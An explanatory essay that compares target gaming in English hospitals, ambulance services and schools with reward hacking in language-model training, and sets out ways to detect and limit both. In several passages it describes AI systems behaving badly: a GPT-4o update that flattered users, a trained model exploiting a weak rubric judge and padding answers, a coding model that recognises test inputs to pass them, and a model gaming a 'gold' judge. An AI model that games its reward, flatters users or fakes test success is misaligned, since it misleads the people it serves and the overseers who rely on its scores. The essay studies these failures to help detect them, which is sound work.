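# Softened targets in public administration and regularized optimization in machine learning as remedies for the gaming of measures

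## How a measure fails once it is rewarded

People who run large organisations or train machine-learning models often cannot measure their goal, so they reward a measurable proxy for it. A government that wants good emergency care rewards hospitals for short waits, and a company that wants a helpful chatbot rewards answers that users like. Most proxies are sensible choices at first, because they rose and fell with the goal before anyone rewarded them. According to Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, such a relationship tends to break down once somebody uses it for control. The social scientist Donald Campbell independently reached much the same conclusion.

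Gaming means raising the proxy in ways that do not serve the goal. Engineers call it reward hacking when a trained model does it. The amount of gaming depends on optimization pressure, which is how strongly an agent is driven to raise the proxy and how able it is to do so. Under light pressure, the goal often improves along with the proxy, but under heavier pressure the goal can stop improving and then get worse. Pushing past that point is called overoptimization. Public bodies try to contain the problem with softer targets and wider sets of measures. Machine-learning developers combine several automatic scorers and use regularization, which means penalties and limits that hold an optimizer back.

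### A hospital and a language model

A national target required the accident and emergency department at Stafford Hospital, in the English Midlands, to see every patient and move them on within four hours. The Healthcare Commission's *Investigation into Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust* (2009) describes what staff did to meet it. Doctors left seriously ill patients so that they could treat minor cases within the limit. Staff moved patients into a clinical decision unit to "stop the clock", although the unit had no staff of its own to monitor them. They rushed others to an assessment ward without a proper diagnosis. Each of these practices improved the recorded waiting time but made care worse. Over three years, deaths among adults admitted as emergencies were 27% to 45% above the number expected from similar hospitals.

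The target explains only some of this. For many months of 2008 the department had one permanent consultant, when professional guidance called for at least three, and an outside adviser estimated that it was short of nurses by about 17 full-time posts. Robert Francis, who led a later public inquiry, primarily blamed the board for not listening to patients. According to a summary by HFMA, an association of health-service finance staff, he attributed the failure only "in part" to the pursuit of access targets, financial balance and a more independent legal status.

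The goal suffered at Stafford, but there is evidence that a waiting target can also advance it. This evidence comes from a related policy, the limits that England set from 2000 on waits for planned hospital treatment. *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) compared England with Scotland, which did not adopt the policy. The targets cut the average wait by 13 days, and the longest waits by much more, with no apparent loss in emergency care or quality. Hospitals removed some patients from the lists, temporarily or permanently, but the researchers concluded that this had not harmed anyone's health.

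On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the language model that then ran ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes part of the problem to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The clicks are informative, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, and each change in the update had looked beneficial when tested alone. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Standard evaluations looked good and trial users liked the new version. A few expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no test in the release process tracked sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update and began to withdraw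 it on 28 April.

OpenAI offered this as an early assessment and suspected other changes too, so the clicks are only a likely contributor. Neither case shows the whole curve, in which progress toward the goal rises and then falls as pressure on a single proxy grows. Researchers have traced such curves in controlled experiments with language models.

### How developers train a language model on a proxy

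A developer starts with a base model, which has learned to predict text, and fine-tunes it on good answers written by people or by existing models. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to a prompt, the developer's reward signals rate them, and an update makes high-rated responses more likely and low-rated ones less likely. People can't rate millions of responses, so developers commonly train a second model, the reward model, to do it. Human raters pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to score answers so that preferred ones tend to score higher. In the usual formula, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the answers' scores. Equal scores give even odds, and a two-point lead gives a probability of about 88%. The reward model therefore estimates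 what raters would choose, which is itself only a proxy for which answer is better.

Engineers call the model in training a policy because it assigns a probability to each possible output. The reference policy is a copy of the model frozen before reinforcement learning began. It is a useful anchor because training has not pushed it towards the reward model's mistakes and it writes the sort of text that people have already looked at. If the reference policy opens one answer in a thousand with a compliment and the trained policy opens one in five that way, the drift shows up in the probabilities even if no one listed flattery as a fault. Hospitals have no equivalent copy from before a target was introduced.

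A rubric makes the scoring more explicit by listing weighted criteria. A judging model, usually another language model, checks an answer against each one and adds up the points to produce a reward. For a question about a child's fever, a rubric might give five points for naming the danger signs, three for the right dose and one for plain wording. An answer that gets the dose and wording right but omits the danger signs scores four out of nine. The developer can see exactly what earns reward, which is hard with a reward model, but a quality that nobody thought to write down earns nothing.

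### Why effort leaves the unmeasured work

Economists model this problem with a principal, who wants something done, and an agent, who does it. In the older models the agent has one task, and the main drawback of strong incentives is that they expose the agent to risk. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) gave the agent several tasks, so that pay also affects how the agent divides attention among them. Their leading example is a plan to pay teachers by pupils' test scores. Its opponents feared that teachers would drop curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill the basic skills that the tests cover.

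The mechanism is easiest to see with two tasks. The agent puts effort t₁ into work that a measure picks up and effort t₂ into work that it misses. Pay consists of a fixed wage plus a bonus α for each unit of measured performance. The agent increases t₁ until one more unit costs as much trouble as the bonus is worth. If both tasks draw on the same hours, more t₁ makes t₂ more burdensome, and t₂ shrinks. For an agent who does not mind risk, the bonus that serves the principal best is

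α = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

Here B₁ and B₂ are the values to the principal of one more unit of each kind of work. The two C terms describe how the agent's costs respond to effort, and their ratio is the amount of t₂ that is lost when t₁ rises by one unit. The best bonus is the value of the extra measured work minus the value of the work it displaces. Suppose an extra hour of test preparation is worth 10 and displaces half an hour of teaching pupils to reason, which is worth 16 an hour. The best bonus is then 10 − 8 = 2, but a school that ignored the displaced work would set it at 10. If the agent dislikes risk and the measure is noisy, the best bonus is smaller still. If doing one task makes the other easier, the measured task deserves a larger bonus than its own value would suggest.

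Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that, under stricter assumptions, the best bonus for a home remodeling contractor is zero. The client can measure whether the job finishes on time but not courtesy or attention to detail. The proof assumes that the contractor finds effort equally burdensome whichever task it goes to, that the contractor will willingly work a certain number of hours without a bonus, and that the job is worthless to the client if the unmeasured qualities get no attention. On a fixed wage, the contractor works those hours and has no reason to resist the client's wishes about how to divide them. Any bonus for finishing on time makes an hour spent on speed pay better than an hour spent on care, so the contractor spends every hour on speed and the job becomes worthless. The fixed wage is best even when the contractor is indifferent to risk.

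In this model, a bonus of one pound does the same damage as a bonus of a thousand, so softening a target by reducing the bonus does not help, and only removing the bonus does. But the model assumes that tasks are perfect substitutes. Real tasks seldom are, so a smaller bonus usually diverts less effort.

Baker (1992) showed in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* that a contract that pays for something other than the principal's objective will generally fall short of the ideal, even when the agent does not mind risk. The size of the shortfall depends on how the measure relates to the objective. Prendergast (1999) reviewed this literature and drew from it the prediction that employers will rarely use explicit pay-for-performance for complex jobs.

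The evidence that Holmstrom and Milgrom collected is consistent with their theory but doesn't settle it. Fast-food franchisees, who own their outlets, kept at least 90% of sales, while managers of near-identical company-owned outlets typically had no explicit incentive pay. But Holmstrom and Milgrom already knew of this pattern when they proposed their explanation. In the contractor example, they also acknowledged a rival explanation, that clients often change the design midway, which would void a completion clause anyway. Propper and colleagues cited the theory as a reason to expect that English waiting targets would lead hospitals to neglect other work, but they found no sign of this, which is evidence against a strong reading of the theory. The multitask model describes the conditions under which rewarding a measure risks such neglect, but researchers have to measure whether a given hospital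 or school meets them.

The analogy is loose because a language model has no working day to divide. But its reward signals all influence the same set of internal numbers, and in OpenAI's account the new signals weakened an older one, much as a bonus for one task draws effort from another. The closest equivalent to a fixed wage would be to skip reinforcement learning and release the reference policy, with whatever helpfulness it learned by imitation.

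### Four ways a proxy fails

Multitask theory assumes an agent with interests of its own, but proxies also fail when nobody is trying to game them. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms of failure, which often occur together.

**Regressional** failure comes from error in the measure. If a score equals the goal plus random noise, choosing the highest score also selects for high noise. If a personnel office hires by a test whose random error is as large as the real spread in ability, an applicant who scores 20 points above average has an expected ability only 10 points above average, on the usual bell-curve assumptions. Similarly, when a developer samples a hundred answers from a model and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest, part of that answer's lead comes from error in the reward model. Manheim and Garrabrant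 say this variant cannot be avoided, since no proxy is exact.

In **extremal** failure, the proxy tracked the goal over the observed range, but optimization leaves that range. A call centre whose calls run from four to eight minutes might notice that clerks with shorter calls solve more problems. If managers then drive the average down to ninety seconds, they are relying on a pattern that nobody has seen at that length. Similarly, when training produces text unlike anything the raters read, a reward model that learned from ordinary prose still returns a score, but that score is an extrapolation.

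**Causal** failure arises when the proxy accompanies the goal without producing it, so acting on the proxy does not advance the goal. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) gives the case of a teacher who notices that pupils who ask questions learn more, and who starts to award marks for asking. Pupils then ask many questions that get in the way of learning. Answer length might be the equivalent for a model. If raters prefer longer answers because they contain more information, training can make answers longer by padding them.

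The **adversarial** variant needs a second party whose aims differ from those of whoever set the measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, caught in 1989 giving her geography classes the answers to statewide tests to improve her performance rating. Similarly, a coding model rewarded when its program passes a set of tests can write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. Malice is not necessary. For Manheim and Garrabrant, it is enough that a reward ties the agent's behaviour to the measure and that the agent finds a way to move the measure that its designer overlooked. The stopped clock at Stafford is adversarial in motive and also causal in mechanism, because the transfer ended the recorded wait and left the patient without proper monitoring.

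### Where weaker pressure helps

Easing off works best against extremal failure. If optimization stops while calls still last five minutes, or while the model's answers still resemble text that people have checked, the old relationship between proxy and goal should roughly hold, but it is hard to know where the familiar range ends.

In causal failure, whether a weaker incentive helps depends on what the agent does to raise the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant note that extreme interventions can achieve less than moderate ones. Giving a few marks for asking questions may encourage some shy pupils to speak, whereas making half the grade depend on questions would produce pointless ones. But if the agent can set the number directly, as by falsifying a record, no incentive of any size does any good, and a weaker one only reduces the waste.

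Pursuing a measure less hard does little to reduce regressional error. In the simple bell-curve model, the applicant with the top score still has the highest expected ability, though it is lower than the score suggests. Choosing a lower-scoring applicant narrows the gap between score and ability, but the person hired will probably be less able. Employers would do better to use a more accurate measure, or at least to discount the score when predicting ability.

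Of the four kinds of failure, softening is least reliable against the adversarial kind. A smaller reward makes cheating less worthwhile, so some agents will stop, but others will carry on because the trick takes them almost no effort. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a simple case in which another party can turn the regulator's selection to its own ends by applying even weak selection, timed to exploit the regulator's choice.

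### Two families of remedy

Most of the remedies in use follow one of two ideas. The first is to optimise the proxy less strongly. A public body can replace "as fast as possible" with a threshold target, which an organisation either meets or misses and gains nothing by exceeding. A developer can add a KL penalty, which reduces the reward in proportion to how far the policy has moved from the reference policy, or can limit how many options the model searches or how long training runs. These remedies leave the proxy's flaws in place but limit how far anyone can exploit them. They suit extremal failure and sometimes causal failure.

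The second idea is to measure with more instruments. Administrators use balanced scorecards, which report measures from different areas of performance side by side, and composite indicators, which combine several measures into one number by a stated rule. Developers use reward-model ensembles, which combine the scores of several reward models, and rubrics, each of which is in effect a composite indicator for a single answer. Extra instruments reduce regressional error because independent mistakes partly cancel. The average of four equally noisy and unrelated scores has half the typical error of one. Extra instruments also address the multitask problem directly, by giving credit for work that used to earn none. Neither benefit applies at a seam, which is a place that no measure covers. A seam may lie between two measures, at the edge of a category, or in an error that all the evaluators share.

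Some remedies belong to neither family. Manheim discusses keeping the measure secret, randomizing it or choosing it after the fact to counter adversarial agents, but he warns that secrecy undermines trust. Holmstrom and Milgrom would redesign jobs so that one worker does the easily measured tasks under strong incentives and another does the rest under weak ones. Another proposal is to use the machine-learning methods in institutions.

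The two main families of remedies can work against each other. Rewarding a new measure creates a new source of pressure and takes weight from the existing measures. OpenAI added its thumbs-up signal to make its set of rewards more complete, but this helped weaken the signal that had been keeping the model honest.

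## Deciding in advance how to tell less gaming from gaming that has moved

An improved score cannot show that a remedy has stopped gaming, because the score is the proxy that people or models were gaming. A hospital whose staff treat patients sooner can report the same waiting time as one whose staff have found a better way to stop the clock before treatment. Anyone who introduces a remedy should therefore choose other evidence beforehand, because someone who looks for success afterwards will nearly always find some number that improved.

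### Four outcomes that look the same

Between 2001 and 2005, a yearly official rating gave each NHS trust in England, a body that runs hospitals or other health services, between zero and three stars. Trusts that missed a few key targets risked a zero rating, and their chief executives risked losing their jobs. Reported performance improved enormously. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, note that 185,000 patients had been waiting more than nine months for hospital admission in March 1998, and that the reported number seven years later was 41. They argue that when reports show a target met, neither the government nor the public can tell which of four things has happened:

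- Performance is what the government wanted, in measured and unmeasured work alike.
- Measured work is as good as the government wanted, but unmeasured work has become unacceptably poor. Eye clinics in Bristol met a target for new outpatients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. As a result, an estimated 25 patients or more lost their vision over two years.
- The figures look fine, but staff have acted against the purpose of the target. General practices had to offer every patient an appointment within two working days, and many responded by refusing to book any further ahead. In one survey, 30% of patients said that their practice did not let them book three or more working days in advance.
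- The organisation missed the target and hid the failure through ambiguous reporting or outright invention.

An audit of the records can test for the last of these. The Audit Commission, then a public spending watchdog, spot-checked data in 55 trusts and concluded that the errors were too small to undermine the national trends. That is good evidence against wholesale fabrication, but it does not test for the other possibilities, since the Bristol clinics could have kept perfect records of their new patients and still gamed the target.

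Bevan and Hood's longer paper, *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006), traces the difficulty to the regulator's ignorance of the people it regulates. Some managers volunteer their own failures, some try honestly to meet the target, some game it when they have a reason and an opportunity, and a few set out to deceive. A regulator that does not know how many managers are of each kind cannot interpret a good score.

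### Where to look

Gaming that moves away from the rewarded measure tends to reappear at the boundaries of what that measure covers. A regulator or developer can list the likely places before the remedy starts.

| Place to check | What may happen there | Usable signal |
|---|---|---|
| Unrewarded tasks | Effort drains away from work that earns nothing | The trend in a neighbouring task with no target, such as follow-up appointments, or the accuracy of a model rewarded for completeness |
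| Cases beside the cut-off | Agents concentrate on cases that can just pass | The whole distribution of results before and after, instead of the share that pass |
| Timing | Performance improves only when somebody counts | Results on the counting date against results on randomly chosen dates |
| Reclassified cases | Awkward cases leave the count | The number of exclusions, transfers and removals, and what became of those cases |
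| Errors every evaluator shares | All the evaluators approve the same bad work | A random sample checked against a different kind of evidence, such as expert opinion or later outcomes |

Ambulance response times offer a convenient way to monitor unrewarded tasks. Bevan and Hamblin (2009) explain in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* that the star ratings required crews to reach 75% of the most urgent calls, category A, within eight minutes. Categories B and C had no eight-minute target, so an analyst can track how often crews reach these less urgent calls in that time. A decline would not prove gaming, because sending crews to the most urgent calls first is sensible, so the analyst has to decide in advance how large a decline is acceptable. Bevan and Hood borrow a description of most health indicators as "tin openers rather than dials", meaning that they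 prompt an inquiry without settling it.

Hospitals know when waits will be counted, so they can time any gaming around those dates. In 2000/01, England applied its 18-month limit on waits only at the end of March. Later ratings counted breaches at the end of every month, which left less room for a yearly rush but still gave managers known dates. Propper and colleagues cite a court case that included allegations that one hospital had deliberately delayed admissions to keep patients off the list at the monthly count, and that staff had moved patients who were close to the limit onto a "deferred list", which the target did not cover. A jump in transfers to that list just before a deadline would suggest reclassification.

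Errors that evaluators share are the hardest to find because the evaluators' agreement looks like confirmation. One approach is to plant an error and see whether the checks catch it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a testbed that gives the judging model a known bias, so that researchers can study how the bias triggers reward hacking and test an automatic detector. An auditor of hospital records could similarly slip a few false records into a sample.

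Checks also need to cover several sites and more than one year. In 2009, New Zealand introduced a target for 95% of emergency patients to leave the department within six hours, a looser limit than England's four. Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target*, studied how and why gaming varied over time and between four health organisations. Hamblin and Shuker (2020), in *Beyond Targets*, describe the study as the first evidence of gaming of that target and say that it fits findings from other countries. A national average, or a single inspection that finds no gaming, could easily miss gaming that varies between sites and over time.

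### England against Wales and Scotland

A comparison group helps separate the effect of a policy from changes that would have happened anyway. If English waits fall by 30 days while Welsh waits fall by 10, a difference-in-differences analysis attributes the extra 20 days to the English policy. The method assumes that, without the policy, waits in the two countries would have changed by the same amount.

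*Naming and shaming* (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, 2009) compared 159 hospital trusts in England with 12 in Wales. The two countries had similar policies before 2001 and similar growth in funding afterwards. English trusts that missed a waiting target faced public shame, while in Wales people believed that failure brought extra money. The study used the number of patients on each trust's waiting list at the end of every quarter from June 1999 to March 2006, grouped by waiting time into three-month bands.

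The targets reduced the long waits. The researchers estimate that, at an English trust with a median number of long waiters, the limits of 18, 15 and 12 months each cut the number waiting beyond the limit to zero. The nine-month limit cut the number waiting between nine and twelve months by 67%.

However, more patients were now waiting three to nine months. The 18-month limit added about 370 patients per trust to the group waiting six to nine months, and 400 to the group waiting three to six months. The 15-month limit added a further 187 and 303 to these groups. Besley and colleagues infer that hospitals met the limits partly by treating long waiters ahead of people who would otherwise have had their operations sooner. They estimate that this made the average English wait up to a month longer in the first two years of star ratings, but the effect had gone by the fourth year.

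Whether the shuffling did harm depends on which patients waited longer. It may be fair to postpone a routine operation for a month to treat someone who has waited seventeen months, but postponing an urgent operation is harder to justify. The data didn't include how ill patients were, so the researchers could detect movement within the queue but not judge the harm it did. They had mainly national figures on quality of care. For example, deaths in hospital fell in England but not in Wales, though the figures excluded deaths outside hospital.

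Wales was also an imperfect comparison. If failure there did bring money, the study compared a harsh regime with one that rewarded failure, rather than targets with no targets. Reported waits in Wales fell sharply in 2004 and 2005, and Bevan and Hood suggest that the English ratings had put pressure on the other countries. When Besley and colleagues reran the analysis counting later Welsh targets as targets too, their estimates of the extra patients in the moderate bands fell by roughly half but remained statistically significant.

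Propper and colleagues compared England with Scotland, using records of individual admissions from April 1997 to March 2004. The average wait fell by 13 days, and the 90th-percentile wait, which only one patient in ten exceeded, fell by 55 days. The shortest waits grew by about a day.

Researchers used these records to search more widely for displacement. Relative to Scotland, English hospitals admitted 11% more non-emergency patients, with no detectable change in emergency admissions or in how long patients stayed. Deaths within 30 days of admission fell by 0.33 percentage points overall and by 2.1 percentage points among heart attack patients.

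Scotland had no comparable records of patients whom hospitals suspended or removed from waiting lists, so a comparison between the countries could not have detected this kind of reclassification. The researchers instead compared English hospitals with one another. For each hospital, they calculated the share of patients on the list who would breach the target by the end of the quarter if they were not treated. When that share was one percentage point higher, admissions rose by just under 1%, suspensions by about 1.9% and removals by about 2.7%.

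Without data from before the targets, a change in English admissions could have been mistaken for large-scale reclassification. Admissions for treatment that follows a timetable, such as a course of chemotherapy, did not count towards the targets, and their share rose by 9.5 percentage points in England relative to Scotland. But the rise had begun before the targets, and hospitals under more pressure did not add more such patients. The share of urgent patients admitted within two weeks also fell in England relative to Scotland, but this divergence had begun before the targets too, so the comparison could not show whether they had delayed urgent care. Hospitals under more pressure were no slower to admit urgent patients.

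The death rates covered only patients treated in hospital, so they are weak evidence that the suspensions and removals were harmless. Propper and colleagues acknowledge that suspended patients may have waited longer for treatment and that some removed patients may never have been treated in hospital. Neither study would have found harm like the blindness in Bristol, because neither had data on follow-up appointments and death rates do not measure loss of sight.

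The studies also disagree about the queue. Propper and colleagues found no pile-up of patients near the limit and no sign that hospitals had changed the order of treatment. They argue that a pile-up would have helped managers little, since the limit fell every year and patients just inside it would soon be outside. The studies may disagree because Besley and colleagues counted people still on the list, whereas Propper and colleagues timed people who had left it for treatment. The choice of comparison country may also explain the disagreement.

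### A weak judge or an incomplete rubric

Developers have an advantage over hospital regulators because they can regrade a model's answers as often as their budget allows. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses regrading to separate two faults. The judging model may give credit for criteria that an answer does not meet, or the rubric may omit something important even though the judging model applies it correctly.

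The researchers trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. In each subject, they trained it once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three judges from different model families (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers against the same rubrics but had no influence on training. Any gap between the training judge's score and the panel's therefore came from the judging.

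During training, the researchers saved copies of the model at regular checkpoints. At each one, they identified the criteria for which the training judge gave credit now but had not at the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that the panel unanimously rejects:

exploitation rate = (weight of new credits that all three panel judges reject) / (weight of all new credits)

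If an answer gains credit for criteria worth 20 points and all three panel judges reject criteria worth 13 of them, the rate is 65%. The rate covers only new credit, to isolate what the model learned in the latest stretch of training. It is conservative because credit that only two of the three judges reject does not count as exploitation.

With the weak judge, the exploitation rate in medicine rose from 39% to 65%, so by the end the panel rejected about two-thirds of the newly won credit. In science it rose from 63% to 75%. The training judge's score kept climbing while the panel's levelled off. With the strong judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Larger models, with two times and more than four times as many parameters, earned higher panel scores, but their exploitation rates under the weak judge rose by a similar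 amount.

HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, provided an outside check. Under the weak judge, the model's HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 of training, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450. Under the strong judge, it peaked at 0.319 and ended at 0.316. By this measure, even training with the weak judge improved the model, but it went on too long.

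The judges tended to err by accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part requirement, crediting a point that it only implied, or matching the general topic instead of the exact claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. This similarity is a reason to suspect that the panel makes some of them too, which Mahmoud and colleagues do not rule out.

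They also compared the judges with medical and scientific experts on a separate set of answers. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement, the panel's unanimous rejections and the strong training judge both scored about 80, so some of the 15% to 21% may reflect the panel's mistakes. The weak judge scored about 75, and its rising exploitation rate is harder to attribute to such mistakes, especially as the HealthBench score fell too.

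Training with a stronger judge did not fix the rubric's flaws. The panel's judges compared answers from the medical model trained with the strong judge with those of the reference policy. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the reference policy on 78.4% when they did not. On seven-point scales, the trained model gained 1.07 for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 2.91 for conciseness and 1.02 for overall quality. Its answers had become nearly three times as long.

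The rubrics are a plausible explanation. About 90% of their weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, and less than 9% rewarded the absence of errors and other faults. Because the points add up, including extra material was an easy way to earn more. Mahmoud and colleagues found that longer answers satisfied more of these criteria, but they call this a correlation because they did not retrain the model on a more balanced rubric.

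The judges without a rubric were not neutral either, because they had instructions to rate conciseness, pay special attention to false claims and prefer a short, accurate answer to a longer list with several errors. Some patients might value thoroughness more than conciseness, but the loss of factual correctness is harder to dismiss as a matter of taste.

### When to stop training

Using three advanced models to check every criterion at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper check, the self-internalization gap, which needs only the model in training. The gap measures how much the model's ordinary answers differ from those it writes when its instructions include the rubric.

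The model first receives a question together with the rubric and writes ten answers. The researchers then calculate the probability that the same model assigns to those answers with the rubric present and with it absent. They take logarithms and average them over tokens, the words or fragments of words that make up the text:

gap = (average log-probability without the rubric) − (average log-probability with the rubric)

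If the averages are −1.5 without the rubric and −1.0 with it, the gap is −0.5. As the model learns to meet the rubric without being shown it, the gap closes towards zero. If the gap stops closing or widens again, the model has stopped learning to meet the rubric, which is the signal to stop training even if the training judge's score is still rising.

In all four main runs, the gap tracked the panel's score closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and it came closest to zero within 100 training steps of the panel's peak. The training judge's score did not help to locate that peak, because it peaked at or near the end of every run. But the gap measures only progress towards the rubric, so a developer can use it as a warning of a bad judge but not of a bad rubric. With the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end of training, although judges without the rubric still preferred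 the reference policy.

### A protocol to write down first

A hospital regulator or a model developer can settle five things before a remedy takes effect.

1. Record a baseline from before anyone could respond to the remedy. English hospitals had begun to cut long waits in the two years before the nine-month limit applied, so figures from just before the deadline would have understated its effect. Several earlier periods are better than one because they reveal existing trends. For a model, the baseline is the reference policy's score on every measure.

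2. Choose a held-out measure, meaning a measure of the goal that nobody rewards or uses in training. If managers' bonuses or a model's updates later come to depend on it, replace it.

3. Find a comparison group that does not receive the remedy. For a model, this is a second training run that differs in nothing else. Each version should run several times if the budget allows. Mahmoud and colleagues could afford only one run of each kind, so they could not measure how much the results vary by chance.

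4. List the seams, with a signal for each, and give the checking to someone independent. Bevan and Hood call for an independent body to investigate whether reported improvements are genuine, and for less predictable assessments so that managers find it harder to prepare for them.

5. Write a rule for declaring failure. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) has a simple one for image generators that learn from their own scoring: the remedy has failed if the model's own score rises while an external panel's score falls. To put the two changes on a common scale, the researchers divide each by the standard deviation of that score at the start. A hospital's rule might declare failure if recorded waits fall while unplanned returns within a week rise by more than 5% relative to the comparison hospitals. The rule should also say what counts as undecided, as with the urgent patients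 in England and Scotland.

A held-out measure is itself a proxy and may share the flaws of the measure it is meant to check. HealthBench scores rose when Mahmoud and colleagues trained with the strong judge, but judges without a rubric rated the trained model's answers to HealthBench questions slightly worse than the reference policy's, at 4.41 against 4.64 out of seven. About three-quarters of the weight in HealthBench's own rubrics also rewards answers for including something. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable judges, describes a worse case, in which a model trained against judges that reason before they score also learned to game the "gold" judge, which was supposed to represent the truth. Its outputs won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing test. It is safer to hold out two measures of different kinds, such as an automatic benchmark and a random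 sample that human experts read, and to investigate whenever they disagree.

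## Asking for enough instead of the most: threshold targets in public services

One way to ease the pressure on a proxy is to ask for enough of it instead of as much as possible. Herbert Simon, an American social scientist, called this way of choosing satisficing and modelled it in *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* (1956). He imagined an animal looking for scattered heaps of food. It sees only a short way ahead and cannot work out the best route, so it wanders until it finds a heap, eats, and rests until it is hungry again. If it also needs water, it can meet both needs well enough without deciding how much water it would give up for a meal. Simon showed that such an animal has a good chance of surviving if food is plentiful enough, given how far it can see and how long it can go without eating.

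A threshold target lets an organisation stop improving a measure once it reaches a set level. A hospital that must deal with emergency patients within four hours, for example, gains nothing by dealing with them in two, so once it has met the target, its staff can turn to work that nobody measures.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of a home contractor, any bonus for each day saved leads the contractor to spend no time on careful work. Suppose the client instead pays a lump sum for finishing by an agreed date, and meeting that date takes 25 hours of a 40-hour week. Spending more hours on speed earns nothing extra, so the contractor can divide the other 15 as the client wishes. But if meeting the date takes all 40 hours, no time remains for careful work, and if it takes 60, the contractor may not try.

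Target-setters also have to trust staff to put the freed effort to good use. Bevan and Hood point out that a threshold gives anyone already exceeding it a reason to let performance slip to the required level, and a stronger reason if next year's target depends on this year's result. A department that used to deal with patients in two hours might start taking three and a half. Patients are worse off unless staff use the time for something more valuable.

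### Pressure at the cut-off

A threshold removes the pressure to improve cases that are safely within it, but also cases too far outside to be brought within it. Suppose a hospital department has a four-hour limit and a doctor has one spare slot. Without help, one patient will leave after 4.2 hours and another after 9. The doctor can cut the first wait to 3.9 hours or the second to 6. Helping the second patient saves three hours rather than 18 minutes, but only helping the first improves the hospital's figures, because a six-hour wait still exceeds the limit.

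Staff rarely know exactly how long a case will take, so the incentive extends a little to either side of the cut-off. The reward for helping someone is the value of a pass multiplied by the increase in that person's chance of passing. Suppose extra tuition would raise a borderline pupil's chance of passing a test from 45% to 65%, a weak pupil's from 1% to 3% and a strong pupil's from 97% to 99%. A school judged by its pass rate gains ten times as much from tutoring the borderline pupil as from tutoring either of the others, even if all three would learn the same amount.

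In *Left Behind by Design* (2010), Derek Neal and Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach report this pattern in Chicago's public schools. The No Child Left Behind Act, a federal law that took effect there in 2002, judged schools by the share of pupils who reached a proficiency standard. The city had introduced a similar scheme in 1996. Neal and Schanzenbach compared pupils who took the tests after each reform with earlier pupils who had started from similar scores. Reading and mathematics scores rose noticeably among pupils in the middle of the range. The evidence of gains among the strongest pupils was mixed. The weakest did no better than before, though the reforms did not clearly harm them.

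The effect of the same incentive is visible in hospital records. Without a target, the number of patients who leave an emergency department should change gradually from one ten-minute period to the next. If the number rises sharply just before four hours and drops sharply just after, the target has probably changed what staff do or what they write down. Economists call this bunching. It shows that people responded to the cut-off, but not whether they treated patients faster, moved them to another room or altered the record.

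### What hospitals and ambulance crews did to pass

Bevan and Hood give evidence that all three happened in England in the early 2000s. Reported performance improved quickly. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in an emergency department fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% between April and June 2004. In 1999–2000, some ambulance services reached only 40% of the most urgent calls within eight minutes. Three years later, the worst service reached nearly 70%. The ambulance target of 75% had existed since 1996, but performance jumped only when the target began to count heavily towards the star ratings, so the consequences of missing the target seem to have mattered more than the number.

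Inspectors found that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" some response times to bring them under eight minutes. The number of responses in accurate records falls unevenly as the minutes pass, but the altered records showed a spike at eight minutes, which strongly suggested that staff had reclassified responses that took between eight and nine. Services also differed over when the clock started and which calls were urgent enough to count. Some put fewer than 10% of emergency calls in the most urgent category and others more than 50%. The rules for that category sometimes led crews to give patients in urgent need a lower priority than less serious cases.

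There were also strong allegations that some services had moved their depots from the countryside into towns, where crews can reach more people within eight minutes. Moving depots can raise the share of calls reached on time without any false records, while making rural patients wait longer. A service could meet the target despite these longer waits, because it was allowed to reach a quarter of its calls late.

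Emergency departments had more ways to influence the count. Departures peaked at four hours, although less sharply than ambulance times did at eight minutes. Doctors reported that hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled planned operations while officials were measuring performance. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until they were confident of dealing with them within four hours of letting them in, which may have delayed those ambulances in reaching other seriously ill people. A separate target required hospitals to find a bed within 12 hours for each emergency admission. Some met it by putting trolleys in hallways and counting them as beds.

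Patient surveys give an independent check on the official figures. In 2004/05, hospitals reported that 96% of emergency patients left within four hours, but only 77% of patients in a national survey said they had. Some patients may have misremembered or started counting earlier than the hospital did, but the gap is large. The survey figure had been 69% two years earlier, so patients also reported an improvement, though a smaller one than the official figures might suggest.

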